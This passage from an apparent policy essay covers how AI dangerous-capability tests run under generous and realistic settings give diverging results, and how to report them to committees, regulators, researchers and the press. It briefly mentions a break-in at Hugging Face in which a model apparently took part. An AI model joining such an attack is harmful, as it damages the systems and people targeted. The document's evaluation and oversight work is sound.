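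Two sound studies in biology can produce opposite headlines. CSIS describes one in which non-experts with a powerful model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A trial with 153 people in a real laboratory found no significant effect of AI on whether they completed a multi-step process. A journalist could cite the first study to show that AI helps novices handle viruses and the second to show that it doesn't. A headline could also exaggerate the first result by treating odds as probability. If 10% of people could write the protocol with the internet alone, 4.7 times the odds would raise this to about 34%, not 47%.

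Details also get lost between the study and the headline. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small and old model, without tools or reasoning. In their example, the abstract reports that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and the newspaper reports that AI fails at it. In their audit, only 2.2% of abstracts about reasoning models mentioned whether reasoning was switched on, so a journalist who reads only the abstract usually can't correct this mistake.

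### Defaults for each audience

The defaults in this table are a proposal, not an established standard. The Code supports parts of the first two columns, such as ample compute and access to a version with few safeguards, but it doesn't set separate defaults for the four audiences.

| | Safeguards committee | Regulator or reviewer | Forecasters and researchers | Press and public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
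| Decision | Which safeguards to add | Whether to accept the company's conclusion | How fast abilities are rising | What to believe, support or use |
| More costly error | A miss, except for a pause | A miss, except for a ban | Neither | Depends on the decision |
| Main setting | Generous, with a realistic test before a pause | Both, partly repeated | Fixed, at several budgets | Realistic for a named user, with the generous result beside it |
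| Compute and time | Until the score levels off or a success costs too much | The company's, then varied | The same steps for every model | What the named user has |
| Internet | Monitored, with known solutions blocked | The company's, then varied | Frozen copy of the web | What the named user has |
| Hints | None, then those staff would give | With and without | None | What the named user would get |
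| Feedback | Practice scores, hidden final test | The same, plus a check of the scoring | The same practice scores for every model, hidden final test | What the named user would get |
| Attempts | About 100 | A repeated sample, plus all the company's logs | A fixed number, with the average and range | The average, with any best result labelled |
| Beside the score | Probability of danger, and of success with more effort | All settings, exclusions and redactions | Version, date, tools, cost and uncertainty | Who used the model, with what help, and how often it worked |

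### One model, two results

Suppose a model has to cut the compute needed to train a small language model by 30%. In the generous test, each attempt lasts a week on 64 chips, and the model gets a hint about which part of the training to change. It succeeds in 6 of 100 attempts. In the realistic test, it gets what the company's researchers normally give it, which is a day on 8 chips and no hint. It fails all 20 attempts.

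The extra help may not explain the difference. If the model had a 6% chance of success in either setting, it would fail all 20 realistic attempts about 29% of the time (0.94²⁰). The reviewer should therefore ask for more attempts in the realistic setting before concluding that the model needs the help.

With the invented error rates used earlier, this pair of results leaves the chance of danger at 20%. That is high enough to justify the logging and security in the earlier example, but not a pause. A committee told only about the success would put the chance at 32% and might pause unnecessarily. If told only about the failure, it would put the chance at 12% and skip any safeguard that becomes worthwhile at, say, 15%.

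| Audience | What it should be told |
|---|---|
| Safeguards committee | "The model succeeded in 6 of 100 attempts with a week, 64 chips and a hint, and in 0 of 20 under our normal working conditions; we put the chance that it is dangerous at 20%, with no allowance for the cost of a miss." |
| Regulator or reviewer | "The two tests differed in time, chips and the hint; we don't yet know which of these mattered, and we attach the logs of all 120 attempts." |
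| Forecasters and researchers | "The success rate was 6% (95% interval 2% to 13%) with a hint and 10,752 chip-hours per attempt, and 0% (0% to 17%) without a hint and with 192 chip-hours." |
| Press and public | "An AI model made training much cheaper in 6 of 100 attempts when it had a week and a hint, but in none of 20 attempts under its developer's usual conditions." |

If a newspaper had only the first result, it could write "AI learns to improve its own training", and its readers wouldn't know about the 94 failures. With only the second result, it could write "AI fails to improve its own training", and readers wouldn't know that a company could probably get a success if it spent enough. If a chip costs $2 an hour, each success in the generous test cost about $360,000, which could be a bargain if the method also worked on a training run costing $100 million.

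### Selective quotation and diverging versions

If a company publishes two results, one from realistic settings and one from generous settings, people can quote whichever suits them. A company that wants to release a model can cite the model's failure under realistic settings, and one that wants investors can cite its success under generous settings. Publishing only one result doesn't solve this, because the company then makes the selection itself and readers can't see what it left out. The company can reduce the problem by deciding before the test which result its summary will give first, and by always reporting both in the same sentence with their settings. Some journalists will still quote only one result, but anyone who checks the source will find both.

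Public and private versions can also diverge, as Anthropic's did in August. OpenAI has had two documents since May, when it added a Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties to its existing Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law. The announcement lists cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control among the risks the new framework covers, but doesn't mention AI self-improvement, which has its own thresholds in the Preparedness Framework. The two may be consistent today, but each time OpenAI changes one it will have to check the other.

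A company can limit this drift by writing the full report first and creating the public version only by deleting material. Both versions should carry the same date and version number, and the public one should mark each deletion. California law requires developers to describe and justify redactions in the documents they publish to comply with it, as far as secrecy allows, and to keep the unredacted text for five years. An outside reviewer can read both versions and judge whether the public one leaves a different impression, as METR did with Anthropic's August report.

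### The cost of generous tests

At $2 per chip-hour, the generous test in the example costs about $2.2 million and the realistic one less than $8,000. Thorough outside review is expensive too. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models. OpenAI supplied the access for free, and METR used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. Few reviewers could afford such work without help from the company they were reviewing.

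An evaluator can save some money by running the realistic test first, since a model that passes it doesn't need the generous one. With the invented error rates used earlier, this would avoid only about one generous test in seven. Stopping at the first success saves much more. At a success rate of 6%, the first success comes after about 17 attempts on average. This cuts the average cost from $2.2 million to about $360,000. The evaluator then learns that the model can succeed but not how often, so forecasters would still want the full test.

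Companies also don't need to run the full test on every version of a model. The Code allows lighter tests during development, with triggers based on time, training compute or what the model has access to. A company can save the expensive full test for models whose results on the lighter tests are close to its threshold. A public fund or a fee on all developers would be a better way to pay for reviewers' computing than free credits from the company under review. California's legislature has passed SB 813, under which the state would certify independent organisations to test these models by January 2028, but certification alone wouldn't pay for the computing they need.

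### When a realistic setting goes out of date

A realistic setting can become outdated within months, because staff give models longer tasks and more chips as the models improve. In the example, the generous test uses 56 times as much compute per attempt as the realistic one. If researchers doubled the compute they normally gave a model every four months, they would reach the generous amount in a little under two years. A generous result therefore also roughly indicates what models may do in ordinary use later.

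The Code requires companies to update their reports when a model's abilities, tools or computing power change materially, and at least every six months for their most capable models on the market, with some exceptions. Six months is too long for a company near its threshold, especially if AI is already speeding up its progress. Three months would be a better default, with an earlier test if the computing power that staff normally use doubles before then.

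The company should also decide in advance how a result in one setting changes what it does in the other. These rules are a proposal too.

| Result or event | What the company does |
|---|---|
| The model fails the generous test | Adds no new safeguards for this ability, and tests again after three months or a material change |
| It passes only the generous test | Adds inexpensive safeguards, removes one kind of help at a time, and repeats the realistic test within three months |
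| It passes the realistic test | Treats the ability as present and adds the full set of safeguards |
| Normal use catches up with the generous setting | Treats the old generous result as realistic, without waiting for a new test |

The last rule matters most when a company is in a hurry. Without it, staff could start giving the model a week and 64 chips while the committee still relied on a test the model had failed with only eight chips. The company should also log how much compute, time and help its researchers give its models, because otherwise nobody would notice when the rule applied.

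Some rules will turn out to be wrong, and a company may have good reasons to change one after seeing a result. If the rules are part of its published framework, California's law requires the company to publish any material change and a justification for it within 30 days. A reviewer who has the test dates can then see whether the company changed the rule before or after it knew the result.
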